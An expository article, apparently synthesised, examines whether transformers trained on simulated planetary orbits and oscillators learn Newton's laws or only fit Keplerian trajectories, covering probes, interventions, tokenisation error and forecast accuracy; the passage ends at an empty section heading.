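# Do transformers trained to predict the next token learn the laws of motion, or only the trajectories? Evidence from simple physics

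## The question, and why it is asked of planets and pendulums

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies most large language models. It takes in a sequence and predicts the next item, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The sequence is usually text, but researchers have also trained transformers on recorded motion, such as the weekly positions of a planet or the swing of a pendulum. These networks can forecast that motion very well, but researchers dispute how they do it. Training may have produced something equivalent to the law of motion, a rule that calculates forces from masses and distances, then uses those forces to calculate the next position. It may instead have produced a predictive shortcut, a rule that continues the curves correctly as long as they resemble those in the training data.

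Many papers ask whether the network contains a "world model", an internal account of a system's state and how that state changes. (The state is the set of quantities that determine the system's future under its law. For a planet, these are its position, its velocity and the masses involved.) *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what the term means. Some researchers use it for a tool for understanding the present situation, others for a tool for predicting the future. A network that only continues ellipses is a decent world model for someone who wants forecasts but not for someone who wants mechanisms, and part of the disagreement over planets comes from this difference.

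### How a transformer learns from positions

A transformer built for text works with tokens, items from a finite vocabulary, so the obvious way to feed it an orbit is to turn positions into tokens. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this by cutting each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A bin is then about 0.014 AU wide, a little over two million kilometres, and a position becomes a pair of bin numbers. For each coordinate the network outputs a probability for every bin. This is next-token prediction, and Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, write out the quantity that it minimises in a planetary model of the same kind:

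L = −Σ log p(next position | positions so far)

If the network gives the correct bin a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6. The penalty depends only on that probability, so it is the same whether the rest goes to the neighbouring bin or to one on the far side of the solar system. The network also has to learn the layout of space from the data, because each bin begins as a random list of numbers that doesn't indicate that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

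The alternative is next-state prediction, in which the network takes coordinates as continuous numbers and outputs the next pair. Training minimizes the squared distance between the predicted and true positions, so an error of 0.2 AU counts four times as much as an error of 0.1 AU. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on orbits. With either method, the network can forecast far ahead by taking its own predictions as input, a process called a rollout.

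Each prediction is based on a limited stretch of past observations, called the context window. Christou and colleagues use a window of 999 entries, shared between a star and its planet, so it covers about 500 moments. That is more than nine years of motion at their shorter sampling interval, about a week, and more than two centuries at their longer one. A model that fits curves needs a long record like this, far more than it would need to apply a law of motion.

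### Kepler's ellipse and Newton's equation

According to NASA, Johannes Kepler published the first two of his three laws of planetary motion in 1609, in *Astronomia Nova*. Under the first law, every planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one of the two foci. An ellipse is a closed curve whose points all have the same total distance to the two foci. Its eccentricity measures how stretched it is, from 0 for a circle to 1 for a completely flattened ellipse. Under the second law, the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Under the third, the square of the orbital period is proportional to the cube of the semi-major axis, which is half the ellipse's longest diameter.

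These laws are enough to forecast a planet's motion. With the Sun at a known focus, three recorded positions determine the ellipse, and further positions help to average out errors. The equal-areas law then gives the planet's place on the ellipse at any later time. This method uses no forces, and Liu and colleagues call a predictor that works this way Keplerian.

Isaac Newton's account starts from acceleration:

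d²r/dt² = −GM r/|r|³

Here r is the arrow from the Sun to the planet, |r| its length, M the Sun's mass and G the gravitational constant. The left side is the planet's acceleration. The minus sign points it at the Sun, and since the arrow r on top has length |r|, dividing by |r|³ leaves a pull that weakens with the square of the distance. A Newtonian predictor computes this acceleration and steps the motion forward. In its simplest form it needs two recent positions, a time step Δt and the value of GM:

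r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms say where the planet would go if it coasted in a straight line, and the last adds gravity's correction.

The two methods agree closely for a planet on a circular orbit. In units where GM = 1, a planet on a circle of radius 1 is at (1, 0), and 0.1 time units earlier it was at (0.99500, −0.09983). Without gravity, it would coast to (1.00500, 0.09983) in the next 0.1 time units. The Newtonian predictor adds gravity's pull, which moves that point back by 0.01 to (0.99500, 0.09983). The Keplerian predictor calculates no force. It turns the planet another 0.1 radians around its circle and gets the same position to five decimal places. The remaining difference comes from the finite time step and disappears as the step shrinks, because the ellipse is the exact solution of Newton's equation for a single planet on a closed orbit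 around a fixed star. Newton, as NASA puts it, explained why Kepler's laws worked. Prediction accuracy on lone planets therefore cannot distinguish a good Keplerian predictor from a good Newtonian one.

Some ways of predicting a planet's motion are cruder than Kepler's. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two ways to predict where a planet will appear in the sky. One draws a smooth curve through the recorded longitudes and latitudes over time and contains no orbit. The other computes the positions of Earth and Mars in space and derives the angles from them. "Only the trajectories" therefore covers a range of methods, and a network that has learned ellipses has already compressed its data considerably. People do something similar when they catch a ball. Liu observes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that nobody integrates Newton's equations to do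 this, and that extending a parabola is quicker and just as accurate.

Several studies use a simpler system than a planet, the harmonic oscillator, for which a weight on a spring is the standard picture. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, write its law as

d²x/dt² + 2γ dx/dt + ω₀²x = 0

where x is the displacement from rest, γ the strength of the damping and ω₀ the natural frequency. Without damping the solution is a sine wave, x = x₀ cos(ω₀t) + (v₀/ω₀) sin(ω₀t), with x₀ and v₀ the starting position and velocity. A pendulum obeys the same equation as long as its swings are small, and so do many vibrating molecules and electrical circuits, which is why physicists reach for it first. It raises the same question as the planet (does the network extend the wave, or compute the acceleration?) but the line between the answers is thinner. For an undamped oscillator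 sampled at regular intervals, the next position equals 2cos(ω₀Δt) times the current one minus the previous one, exactly. Whether a network that computes this is continuing a curve or applying a law is hard to say, and perhaps not worth settling.

### What "causal" adds to "predictive"

The difference between Kepler and Newton appears when the system changes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) places models on a scale. At one end are differential equations, which describe the physical mechanism and so also predict the effects of an intervention, a deliberate change to part of the system. At the other end are statistical models, which predict well only while conditions stay the same. In the paper's example, the number of storks predicts birth rates across Europe reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not raise them.

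For an orbit, the interventions are changes to a mass, a force or a velocity. Suppose the star's mass suddenly doubles in the circular orbit described above. Replacing M with 2M in Newton's equation gives the new orbit, an ellipse that brings the planet as close as a third of its old distance from the star and shortens its year to 38% of what it was. A Keplerian predictor that relies on positions from before the change still predicts the old circle.

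Some of these changes are harder for a curve-fitter than others. If a passing body gives the planet a brief kick, the planet moves onto a new ellipse, and a Keplerian predictor can recover once it has a few positions from after the kick. If the change adds a lasting force, such as drag or the pull of a second heavy planet, the path generally stops being an ellipse, so refitting an ellipse will not work. A new force is therefore a better test than a new velocity. A fair test must also give the model the information it needs. The orbit-predicting transformers of Vafa and colleagues and of Christou and colleagues receive positions and a marker for the sampling interval, but no masses. Even a predictor that knew Newton's laws could not forecast the effect of a doubled mass without being told of the change or seeing some of the motion that follows.

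Schölkopf and colleagues warn that differential equations can correctly describe how a system evolves and still miss the causal mechanism. For example, the spring law with a suitable ω₀ reproduces a circular orbit exactly, although there is no spring. But it predicts that the pull on the planet would get stronger farther out, whereas gravity gets weaker.

### Predicting, encoding and using

The literature often conflates three claims about a trained network: that it predicts the motion, that it encodes a physical quantity such as force or energy, and that it uses that quantity to predict. Each claim needs a different test, and there can be excellent evidence for one even when another is false.

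Researchers test the claim about prediction by having the model forecast trajectories kept out of its training data. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It equals 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and less than 0 for worse ones. Errors can be sizeable even when R² is high. A score of 0.99 allows a typical error of one tenth of the spread in the data, and 0.9 allows almost a third. It also matters whether the score covers a single step or a long rollout. Christou and colleagues stress that accurate short forecasts do not guarantee physically coherent motion over longer stretches.

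To find out whether a network encodes a quantity, researchers look at its activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an answer. They hold the network fixed and fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations chosen to match the quantity as closely as possible, then test the probe on fresh data. If it reproduces the force on the planet, the force is readable from the network. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more powerful one might work out the force from the positions on its own, and its success would then be little evidence about the network.

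Some studies score their probes by R² and others by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line. The two scores can't be used interchangeably, because force readings that are exactly double the true values correlate perfectly with them but have a bad R².

A network may encode a quantity without using it to make predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its current one. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy with an R² of 1.00, but when they replaced the energy value inside the network with the value from a different swing, the prediction hardly changed. Angle and velocity already determine the next state, so the network can predict it without using the energy.

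The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the network lacks the underlying rule. Kantamneni and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose a network must predict y₂ from x₁, y₁ and x₂, where y = wx. It can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply by x₂, or it can compute x₂/x₁ and multiply by y₁, which gives the same answer without computing w. A probe for w would succeed on a network that uses the first method and fail on one that uses the second, though both follow the rule.

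Testing whether a network uses a representation requires intervening in its computation, as Liao and Cao did. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, replaces part of its activation on one with the corresponding part from the other, and observes what happens to the output. If the forecast shifts as it should for a planet under a stronger pull, the network was using its representation of the pull. A null result is weaker evidence because, as Liao and Cao point out, a network may hold the same quantity in several places, and overwriting one copy leaves it able to use the others.

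Vafa and colleagues object that a probe may recover many different descriptions of the system from the same activations without showing which one the network relies on. They instead use fine-tuning, which means training the network further on a new and usually small dataset, such as one that pairs orbits with the forces on the planet. A few examples don't determine the answers for all other cases, so the network falls back on the kind of function it tends to learn, its inductive bias. If earlier training has organised orbits by masses, distances and velocities, a handful of forces should be enough for the network to get the rest right. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explains that Kepler and Newton did equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas carried over to others. It is sensible to want this from a scientific model, but the method tests whether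 knowledge transfers to a new task, and a network could conceivably use forces in its forecasts and still transfer badly.

After fine-tuning, the researcher has a large table of predicted forces, which symbolic regression can summarise as a formula. A program searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits the numbers. If the forces follow Newton's law, the result should be close to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the squared distance. The program returns its best formula even when none fits well, so a bizarre result more likely means that the predicted forces follow no simple law than that the network has learned a strange one.

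### Why toy physics, and what it costs

All of these tests need known correct answers. To fit a probe for force, researchers need the true force at every moment, and to judge a forecast after a change of mass, they need to know what the planet would really have done. Vafa and colleagues therefore use only domains whose true state is known, and Liu and colleagues choose planetary motion because its correct world model is a few differential equations. Nobody has such answers for text or human behaviour, but a simulation of a planet provides them easily and in any quantity.

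The simplifications make the data less realistic, though some, such as exact positions and motion in a flat plane, look harmless. Vafa and colleagues drew the shapes of their orbits from those of known planets around other stars. But they left out the planets' pull on one another, which is reasonable because planets are very light compared with their star. They then generated each trajectory by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time, so every orbit in the training data is a perfect ellipse. Liu and colleagues simplified further by fixing the Sun at the origin and using the same value of GM for every orbit.

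This setup favours learning Kepler's ellipses over learning Newton's law. The simulation omits the planets' pulls on one another, which would make their orbits depart from ellipses, and Liu concedes that a purely geometric approach fails once motion becomes chaotic. When every orbit is a perfect ellipse, a network that only fits ellipses makes no mistake that its training could correct. Failure to find Newton's law under these conditions is therefore a milder criticism of transformers in general than it may sound. Likewise, a network that computes the right force when GM is fixed has not had to handle a change of mass.

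### The disagreement

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues found no Newtonian mechanics in a transformer that predicts orbits almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the training, particularly the division of space into tokens and the long context window. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the test was at fault, because its fine-tuning overwrote physics that a linear probe could still read from the frozen network.

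## What recorded trajectories can and cannot reveal

The fairness of the tests depends on what a record of an orbit contains. A network isn't at fault for missing a quantity that its training data do not determine, and it deserves little credit if the quantity follows from the data in a line of algebra. The star's mass can be worked out from the record with some effort. The planet's mass mostly cannot, which is a problem because the force on the planet depends on it.

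### From two positions to the third

A list of positions contains no accelerations, but they are easy to extract. Expand the positions one time step after and one time step before the present, with v for velocity and a for acceleration:

r(t + Δt) = r(t) + vΔt + ½aΔt² + …

r(t − Δt) = r(t) − vΔt + ½aΔt² − …

Adding the two lines cancels the velocity, and moving one term across gives the Newtonian stepping rule:

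r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

The cubic terms also cancel, so the remaining error shrinks with the fourth power of the time step. If the Earth's position is sampled weekly, the error is about 0.00002 AU, roughly a thousandth of gravity's contribution.

Under gravity, the acceleration a equals −GM r/|r|³, which depends only on the current position r and on GM. Liu and colleagues use the same GM for every orbit, so a network can store that value in its weights during training. Two positions are then enough to predict the third.

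Vafa and colleagues instead draw each star's mass at random between 0.5 and 5 solar masses, and the network never receives it. Suppose two planets, each 1 AU from its star, have the same position last week and the same position this week, but one star has one solar mass and the other has two. The network can't distinguish the systems from those two positions alone, yet next week the planet orbiting the lighter star will be 0.0145 AU closer to its star than a straight line would put it, and the other planet 0.029 AU closer.

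A third position does, because the stepping rule also works backwards:

GM ≈ |r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)| × |r(t)|² / Δt²

The expression between the first pair of bars is the second difference of the positions. In units of AU, years and solar masses, G is 4π², or about 39.5. A week is 0.0192 years, so a second difference of 0.0145 AU at a distance of 1 AU gives GM = 0.0145/0.000367 = 39.5, which corresponds to one solar mass. With exact positions, a varying star mass only lengthens the history a predictor needs from two positions to three.

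The rule does need short steps, and half of Vafa and colleagues' sequences have six months between observations. In six months an Earth-like planet crosses to the far side of its star. Its true second difference is 4 AU, but the rule would give 9.9. A planet at 0.3 AU, the smallest orbit in their data, circles a Sun-like star three times between observations. A Newtonian predictor would have to take many small internal steps to bridge such a gap, which would be difficult for a transformer with twelve layers. A predictor that fits an ellipse can bridge it easily. It can also get the star's mass from Kepler's third law, since GM = 4π²a³/T², where a is the semi-major axis and T is the period. So these sequences favor ellipse-fitting, apart from any advantage it gets from the simulated orbits being perfect.

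### The planet's mass drops out

Newton's law of gravitation puts the force on a planet of mass m at GMm/r². Newton's second law says that acceleration is force divided by mass. Together they give

a = (GMm/r²)/m = GM/r²

and m has gone. Heavy and light planets fall alike. Vafa and colleagues draw planet masses from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of a solar mass, so two of their planets can follow the same path, point for point, while the forces on them differ by a factor of 10,000. The path fixes the acceleration, and with it GM, but it doesn't fix the force.

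In a real planetary system, a planet's mass would show up in the trajectories in other ways. The planet pulls on the star, which wobbles by m/M times the planet's distance. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so it moves the Sun by only 0.005 AU, a third of one bin, and Vafa and colleagues treat the star's movement as negligible. Planets also pull on one another, but the simulation leaves this out.

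This problem affects the force test, in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their network to output the force on the planet, but their appendix shows that they dealt with much of it. When the target was the force vector, they rescaled each sequence so that its largest force had length one, which cancels both masses. The rescaled vector points toward the star, and its length is the square of the ratio of the planet's closest distance from the star to its current distance, so the target depends only on the geometry of the orbit.

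When they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force, they kept the masses in the target and added two labelled moments from every test system to the fine-tuning data. The two masses stay constant within a system, so one known force at a known distance fixes their product, and every other force in that system follows from the distance. But the transformer's input is still only the orbit, and the labels affect its predictions only through its weights. To use them, it must identify each of a thousand systems by its orbit and recall that system's constant. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the true state, including the masses. It is therefore a good check on the symbolic regression, but it had an easier task than the transformer.

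Internò and colleagues instead extracted a formula for the force from the frozen network. The formula contains the distance and the star's mass but not the planet's mass, as one would expect if the trajectories revealed only the planet's acceleration.

### Two bodies of similar mass

The planet's mass can be inferred from the trajectories when it is large enough to move its partner noticeably. Two bodies always satisfy m₁r₁ = m₂r₂, where r₁ and r₂ are their distances from their common centre of mass. A single snapshot therefore gives the ratio of the masses, and Kepler's third law gives their sum from the separation and the period.

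If two bodies stay 1 AU apart and circle each other once a year, one at 0.25 AU from the centre and the other at 0.75 AU, their trajectories determine the force between them. The period and separation give a total mass of one solar mass, and the distances from the centre show that the inner body has 0.75 of it and the outer body 0.25. The inner body accelerates at 9.87 AU per year squared and the outer one at 29.6. Multiplying each acceleration by the body's mass gives 7.4 both times, as Newton's third law requires, since the two pulls must be equal and opposite.

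Vafa and colleagues ran this case as a check. They trained a transformer on 10 million two-body systems in the centre-of-mass frame, with both masses between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, and got nearly identical results. This largely answers the complaint that the planet's mass was unknowable. The answer is incomplete because bodies this light barely bend each other's paths. Two bodies 20 AU apart with a total mass of 0.01 solar masses take almost 900 years to complete one orbit. A weekly sequence covers less than ten years, and over that time their relative motion departs from a straight line by about 0.011 AU, less than one bin. Such a sequence shows the mass ratio clearly but the total mass, and so the force, only faintly. The six-month sequences cover about 250 years and show the total mass and force much better.

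Masses can also be inferred from the trajectories of many bodies that pull on one another. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) fitted a graph network, which computes an interaction for every pair of objects, to 30 years of motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Each of the 31 bodies had one adjustable number in place of its mass. Symbolic regression on the learned interaction recovered Newton's law of gravitation, and refitting the masses with that formula gave nearly exact values.

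The result depended on assumptions that a plain transformer lacks. Lemos and colleagues built in Newton's second and third laws, so two bodies had to pull on each other with equal and opposite force, and dividing that force by each body's mass had to give its acceleration. They also set the Sun's mass to 1, because doubling every mass and every force leaves all the accelerations unchanged. Even 30 years of observations of the whole solar system therefore give only relative masses. Converting these to kilograms requires a laboratory measurement of the gravitational constant.

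### What rounding does to the record

So far the positions have been exact, but a network that reads tokens sees only bins, each 0.0143 AU wide. At 1 AU from a star of one solar mass, a weekly step gives aΔt² = 39.5 × 0.000367 = 0.0145 AU. Gravity's whole contribution to the next position is about one bin. Farther out it falls with the square of the distance:

| Distance from a one-solar-mass star | aΔt² for a weekly step | aΔt² for a six-month step |
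|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 1.0 bin | step too long for the rule |
| 10 AU | 0.010 bin | 6.9 bins |
| 40 AU | 0.0006 bin | 0.43 bin |

Rounding shifts each coordinate by up to half a bin in either direction, an error with a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 bin. The second difference adds three such errors with weights 1, −2 and 1. If they are independent, its variance is (1 + 4 + 1)/12 = 0.5, and its standard error is 0.71 bin. The pull that a predictor could compute from three successive weekly positions is therefore only slightly larger than the rounding error at 1 AU. At 10 AU, the error is seventy times as large as the pull.

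The main difficulty is rounding, not gravity. Extrapolating in a straight line from two rounded positions gives an error of 0.65 bin, so a predictor limited to two positions would often choose the wrong bin even for a planet with no force acting on it.

A predictor can reduce the effect of rounding by combining many observations. If it fits a parabola to n successive positions, the error in its estimate of aΔt² is about 7.7/n^2.5 bins. To estimate the gravitational pull at 10 AU to within 10%, it needs about 36 weekly positions, or eight months of motion. A good forecaster of tokenised weekly orbits must therefore use a long history, whether it learns the laws of motion or only the trajectories.

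Attention to observations from years ago is no evidence that a tokenised network fits ellipses, as a Keplerian model would. A Newtonian predictor working with tokens could also use hundreds of past positions to estimate the current position, the velocity and GM, and then apply the law of motion to those estimates, much as engineers track satellites. Long memory and a Keplerian model did occur together in the context-length experiment of Liu and colleagues, but that experiment used continuous coordinates.

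### Two descriptions of one orbit

For a lone planet on a closed orbit, the numbers that define the ellipse and the numbers in Newton's equation carry the same information. Take units in which GM = 1, and a planet at distance 1 from its star, moving at right angles to the line between them at speed 1.2. Newton's mechanics gives the semi-major axis through

1/(semi-major axis) = 2/r − v²/GM = 2 − 1.44 = 0.56

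so it is 1.786. The shape and orientation come from the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, an arrow that points towards the orbit's closest approach and whose length is GM times the eccentricity. With h = xv_y − yv_x, its components are

A_x = v_y h − GM x/r and A_y = −v_x h − GM y/r

For a planet at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 1.2), h is 1.2 and the vector is (0.44, 0). The eccentricity is 0.44, and the planet is at its closest approach. Liu and colleagues count this as a Keplerian quantity when they probe their networks, but it can be computed from one position, one velocity and GM, without any history.

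The calculation also works in reverse, from the orbit to the acceleration. An ellipse with a semi-major axis of 1.786 and a period of 15.0 has GM = 4π² × 1.786³/15.0² = 1. At its farthest point, a distance of 2.57, the acceleration must be 1/2.57² = 0.15. A predictor that encodes the ellipse and the period needs only a short calculation to get the acceleration at any point.

The two predictors therefore agree at every distance and eccentricity, not only on circular orbits, so neither more data nor a longer rollout will distinguish them. In practice their errors may grow differently, since a predictor that takes finite steps gradually drifts, while one that refits an ellipse to noisy points gives predictions that fluctuate. But these differences are numerical, and a good enough version of either method removes them.

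This equivalence also complicates the interpretation of probes. If a network stores the ellipse, the force can be computed from its activations. Restricting probes to linear functions makes the test informative, because force is a nonlinear function of the ellipse's parameters and the planet's position on it. If a linear probe recovers the force accurately, the network has put the force into a form that is easy to read out, but it may still store the ellipse as well.

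### When observation can identify a law

In *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, Yuan and Liu (2026; Jun Liu, not the Ziming Liu who led the orbit study) ask what a learner of any architecture could recover from a given set of experiments. Their main example is a circular orbit that either gravity or a spring could produce. Even an endless, noiseless recording of the orbit fits both laws, but releasing the object from rest at twice the radius distinguishes them. In units where the circle's radius and the acceleration there are both 1, the object's initial acceleration is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring law. After 0.4 time units, its distance from the center differs by 0.138 between the two laws. With a sensor error of 0.1, a guess based on one release is wrong about a quarter of the time, and a guess based on ten is wrong about 1.5% of the time.

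Their general theorem concerns a known family of candidate laws. The family must be compact, which roughly means that a finite list of its members can approximate all of them as closely as one likes, and the experimental readings must vary continuously with the law. A learner with a large enough budget can then recover the law to any desired accuracy if and only if every two different laws in the family give different average readings in at least one permitted experiment.

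The orbital datasets do rather well by this standard. The simulator varies the starting conditions, which serves much the same purpose as letting the transformer choose its experiments. The orbits in Vafa and colleagues' dataset have an average eccentricity of about 0.22, so most planets pass through a range of distances from the star. Each network's training data rules out a spring law, because a spring would put the star at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus.

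Other assumptions fit less well. Yuan and Liu work in fixed physical coordinates, but a tokenised network starts with bins in no particular order. They assume random sensor noise with a known spread, but rounding error depends on the planet's position. The theorem also shows only that the data are enough for some learner to find the law, not that gradient descent on a transformer will find it.

In their framework, the goal is to recover the field, the rule that assigns a rate of change to every state. Two formulas that produce the same field count as the same law. By that definition, a Keplerian predictor has recovered Newton's law on undisturbed orbits, because motion along its ellipses has exactly the acceleration GM/r² towards the star. Calling it a mere curve-fitter must then mean either that it would fail beyond undisturbed orbits or that its internal computation has the wrong form.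 Both objections are reasonable, but they require different evidence.

Recovering a field also takes a lot of data when the learner assumes little about it. Yuan and Liu show that if the field is known only not to change too abruptly, the amount of data needed grows as ε^−(d+4)/2, where ε is the squared error and d is the number of dimensions. Motion in a plane has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, so halving the squared error takes sixteen times as much data. It would take eight times as much if the learner could observe the field directly. A learner that assumes the field follows a power of the distance needs to find only a constant and an exponent, which is why built-in assumptions such as those of Lemos and colleagues help so much.

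Some differences between candidate laws never appear in any trajectory. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) gives an example in which a model of a simulated fluid learns an energy function, and its designers supply the rule that turns energy into motion. Adding a constant to one part of the learned function changed the energies but not the motion. Over 16 runs of 200 steps, the forecasts differed by a normalised squared error of 10⁻²⁷, which is computer rounding error. The same is true of planets, because only differences in potential energy affect their motion. A fair test of whether a network encodes energy must therefore accept any additive constant, as a linear probe with an adjustable offset does automatically.

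### What would separate Kepler from Newton

It is harder to learn from recorded trajectories what would happen if somebody interfered. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, restates the standard result in causal inference that passive prediction does not identify what would happen under other actions unless the learner has interventions in its data or makes further assumptions. This qualification matters because how much can be inferred from the orbital data depends on the intervention.

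No training sequence shows a star whose mass suddenly doubles, but the dataset of Vafa and colleagues contains many stars of different masses. If a star that has just changed mass pulls like one that always had its new mass, those systems show how the planet will move. A sudden change in the planet's velocity is similar. Unless the change throws the planet out of the system, the planet continues from a state that some undisturbed orbit also passes through. In both cases, the motion can be predicted from the data and one mild assumption.

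A lasting extra force is different because only one star pulls on each planet in these simulations, so no trajectory shows two accelerations adding together. Accelerations do add in nature, but the training data neither confirm nor contradict this. If the experimenter specifies the new influence as a force rather than an acceleration, predicting the motion also requires the planet's mass, which the orbit doesn't reveal. A network that fails to predict motion under an extra force, having seen no examples of it, may still have learned everything it could from its data. The test is much fairer if the network first sees some perturbed motion, either in training or in its context window, and then has to predict the effect of a disturbance of a new size or direction.

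Training on systems whose planets pull noticeably on one another would also penalise a model that relies on perfect ellipses, and the planets' masses would begin to affect their positions. A model could still succeed by using an ellipse that slowly turns and changes shape, which is how astronomers calculated perturbations for centuries. But in a system of several planets, the obvious source of those corrections to the ellipse is the planets' mutual pulls.

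Without new data, the remaining option is to look inside the network. Reading out the force is not enough, because the force can easily be computed from the orbit, and the orbit from the force, so the experimenter has to change the network's internal values. Suppose a network holds one value for the current acceleration and another for the orbit's eccentricity. On an undisturbed orbit, the two are always consistent. The experimenter can overwrite the acceleration and leave the eccentricity as it was, a combination that no real orbit could produce. If the predicted next position shifts by the change in acceleration times Δt², the network was using the acceleration to compute each step. If the prediction stays on the old ellipse, the network was either following the ellipse or using another copy of the acceleration.

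## A transformer that forecasts orbits, and what its accuracy shows

A Keplerian and a Newtonian predictor make the same forecasts for an undisturbed orbit, so accurate forecasts can't be used to tell them apart. But the orbital transformer of Vafa and colleagues, the focus of most of the debate, forecasts well enough to rule out several cruder methods.

### The simulated systems and the network

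The transformer has 109 million weights, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its training data came from 10 million simulated planetary systems. Each has one to ten planets, with every number equally likely. The planets' semi-major axes are spread evenly from 0.3 AU, a little inside Mercury's orbit, to 42 AU, well beyond Neptune's.

Each sequence has 1,000 entries, which give the position of every body at the first moment, then of every body one interval later, and so on. Each entry is two tokens, one for x and one for y, so 10 million sequences contain 20 billion tokens. Because the bodies share the entries, a lone planet gets about 500 of them, but each planet in a system of ten gets only about 90. That covers less than two years of motion in the weekly sequences, or 45 years in the six-month ones. To continue a planet's path, the network also has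 to pick out that planet's earlier positions from among the others. Vafa and colleagues trained the network for 25 passes through the dataset, on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

They also tried continuous coordinates with squared error, but bins worked better. Liu and colleagues suggest that rounding each prediction to a bin removes small errors that would otherwise build up in a rollout. In their own experiments, though, continuous coordinates worked better once they added noise to the training data.

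### How large the errors are

The transformer's R² is above 0.9999 on systems kept out of training. This is less impressive than it looks, because the positions vary so much. The planets are typically some 20 AU from the average of their own orbit along each axis, so an R² of 0.9999 allows a typical error of a hundredth of that, which is 0.2 AU or fourteen bins. A predictor that repeats a planet's last position would score about 0.998 at six-month intervals.

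The squared errors that Vafa and colleagues publish are more informative, but they come without units. They can't be in AU, since guessing the average of an orbit would then miss by only 0.4 AU. They make sense if the coordinates were first divided by 50, so that they run from −1 to 1. On that reading, repeating the last position gives a typical one-step error of 0.96 AU per coordinate, and planets drawn from the ranges above should give about 1 AU. Converted in this way, the errors of a transformer trained only on six-month intervals, with 1 million systems and 2 billion tokens, are as follows:

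| Typical error per coordinate | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | 20 AU | 19 AU | 13 AU |
| Previous position | 0.96 AU | 1.4 AU | 4.4 AU |
| Transformer | 0.016 AU | 0.016 AU | 0.031 AU |

The transformer's error is about one bin at the first step and about two at the last. In another version of the paper, the one-step error is half a bin, close to the limit set by rounding, but the error at 100 steps is 0.3 AU. The uncertainty in the squared error at 100 steps is almost as large as the squared error itself, which suggests that a few bad trajectories account for most of it.

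The forecast horizon is less clear than the units. The table captions count 1, 5 and 100 steps from position 500 in the sequence, but the text beside one table says the network sees 50 steps and then forecasts 1, 5 and 10 steps ahead. If a step is six months of a planet's motion, repeating an old position should give an error of about 4 AU after five steps, because most planets in the data move slowly and end up almost five times as far away after five steps as after one. The table gives 1.4 AU. The steps may instead count entries in the sequence, so that the fifth entry ahead is often some planet's next position. That would explain the second column, but it would put the error in the third column above 7 AU, and the table gives 4.4. It is therefore uncertain whether "100 steps" means a forecast of fifty years, though the transformer's lead over both baselines is large on any reading.

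### What the accuracy rules out

Comparison with the two baselines rules out the simplest explanations for the transformer's accuracy. A network that had learned only where a planet usually is, or only that it doesn't move far between observations, would do no better than the baselines.

Memorizing the training set is not enough to explain this accuracy either. Five numbers fix an orbit and a planet's place on it: the semi-major axis, the eccentricity, the orientation, the starting point and the star's mass. The dataset has about 55 million orbits, enough to cover every combination of only about 35 values of each number. Neighbouring orbits would then differ by more than 1 AU in semi-major axis. Recalling the most similar orbit would usually give errors far larger than 0.016 AU, so the network must at least interpolate.

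Copying from similar earlier stretches is harder to dismiss. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes a forecaster that needs no training. It finds the stretch of the earlier record that most resembles the last few observations and copies what came next. On 135 chaotic systems, it beat all six pretrained forecasting models tested. One of those models, Chronos, represents a time series as bins and learns by next-token prediction, as the orbital transformer does. Zhang and Gilpin report that Chronos often forecasts by copying in this way. They connect this copying to induction heads, small circuits that form in transformers during training and repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

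Neither baseline in the table tests for this method, but the six-month interval between observations limits its accuracy, even on a closed orbit, which repeats. A planet 10 AU from a star like the Sun moves about 1 AU between observations. When it comes round again, the nearest earlier observation will typically be about a quarter of an AU from its present position, and a copied forecast will be off by about the same amount. To get within 0.016 AU, the network would have to interpolate between observations, and a network that does this accurately is already close to fitting the orbit.

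The argument is weaker at both ends of the range. A planet at 0.3 AU orbits so often that dozens of earlier observations lie on a circle less than 2 AU around, and one of them will usually be close enough to the next position to copy. A planet at 40 AU may not complete an orbit within the sequence, so there is nothing to copy, but gravity bends its path so little in six months that a straight line misses by less than a bin. The network could use a different method for each kind of planet and still be very accurate on average. Sorting the errors by orbital distance, and adding straight-line extrapolation and Zhang and Gilpin's copying as baselines, would be a much better test than a slightly higher R².

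### Does the energy stay constant?

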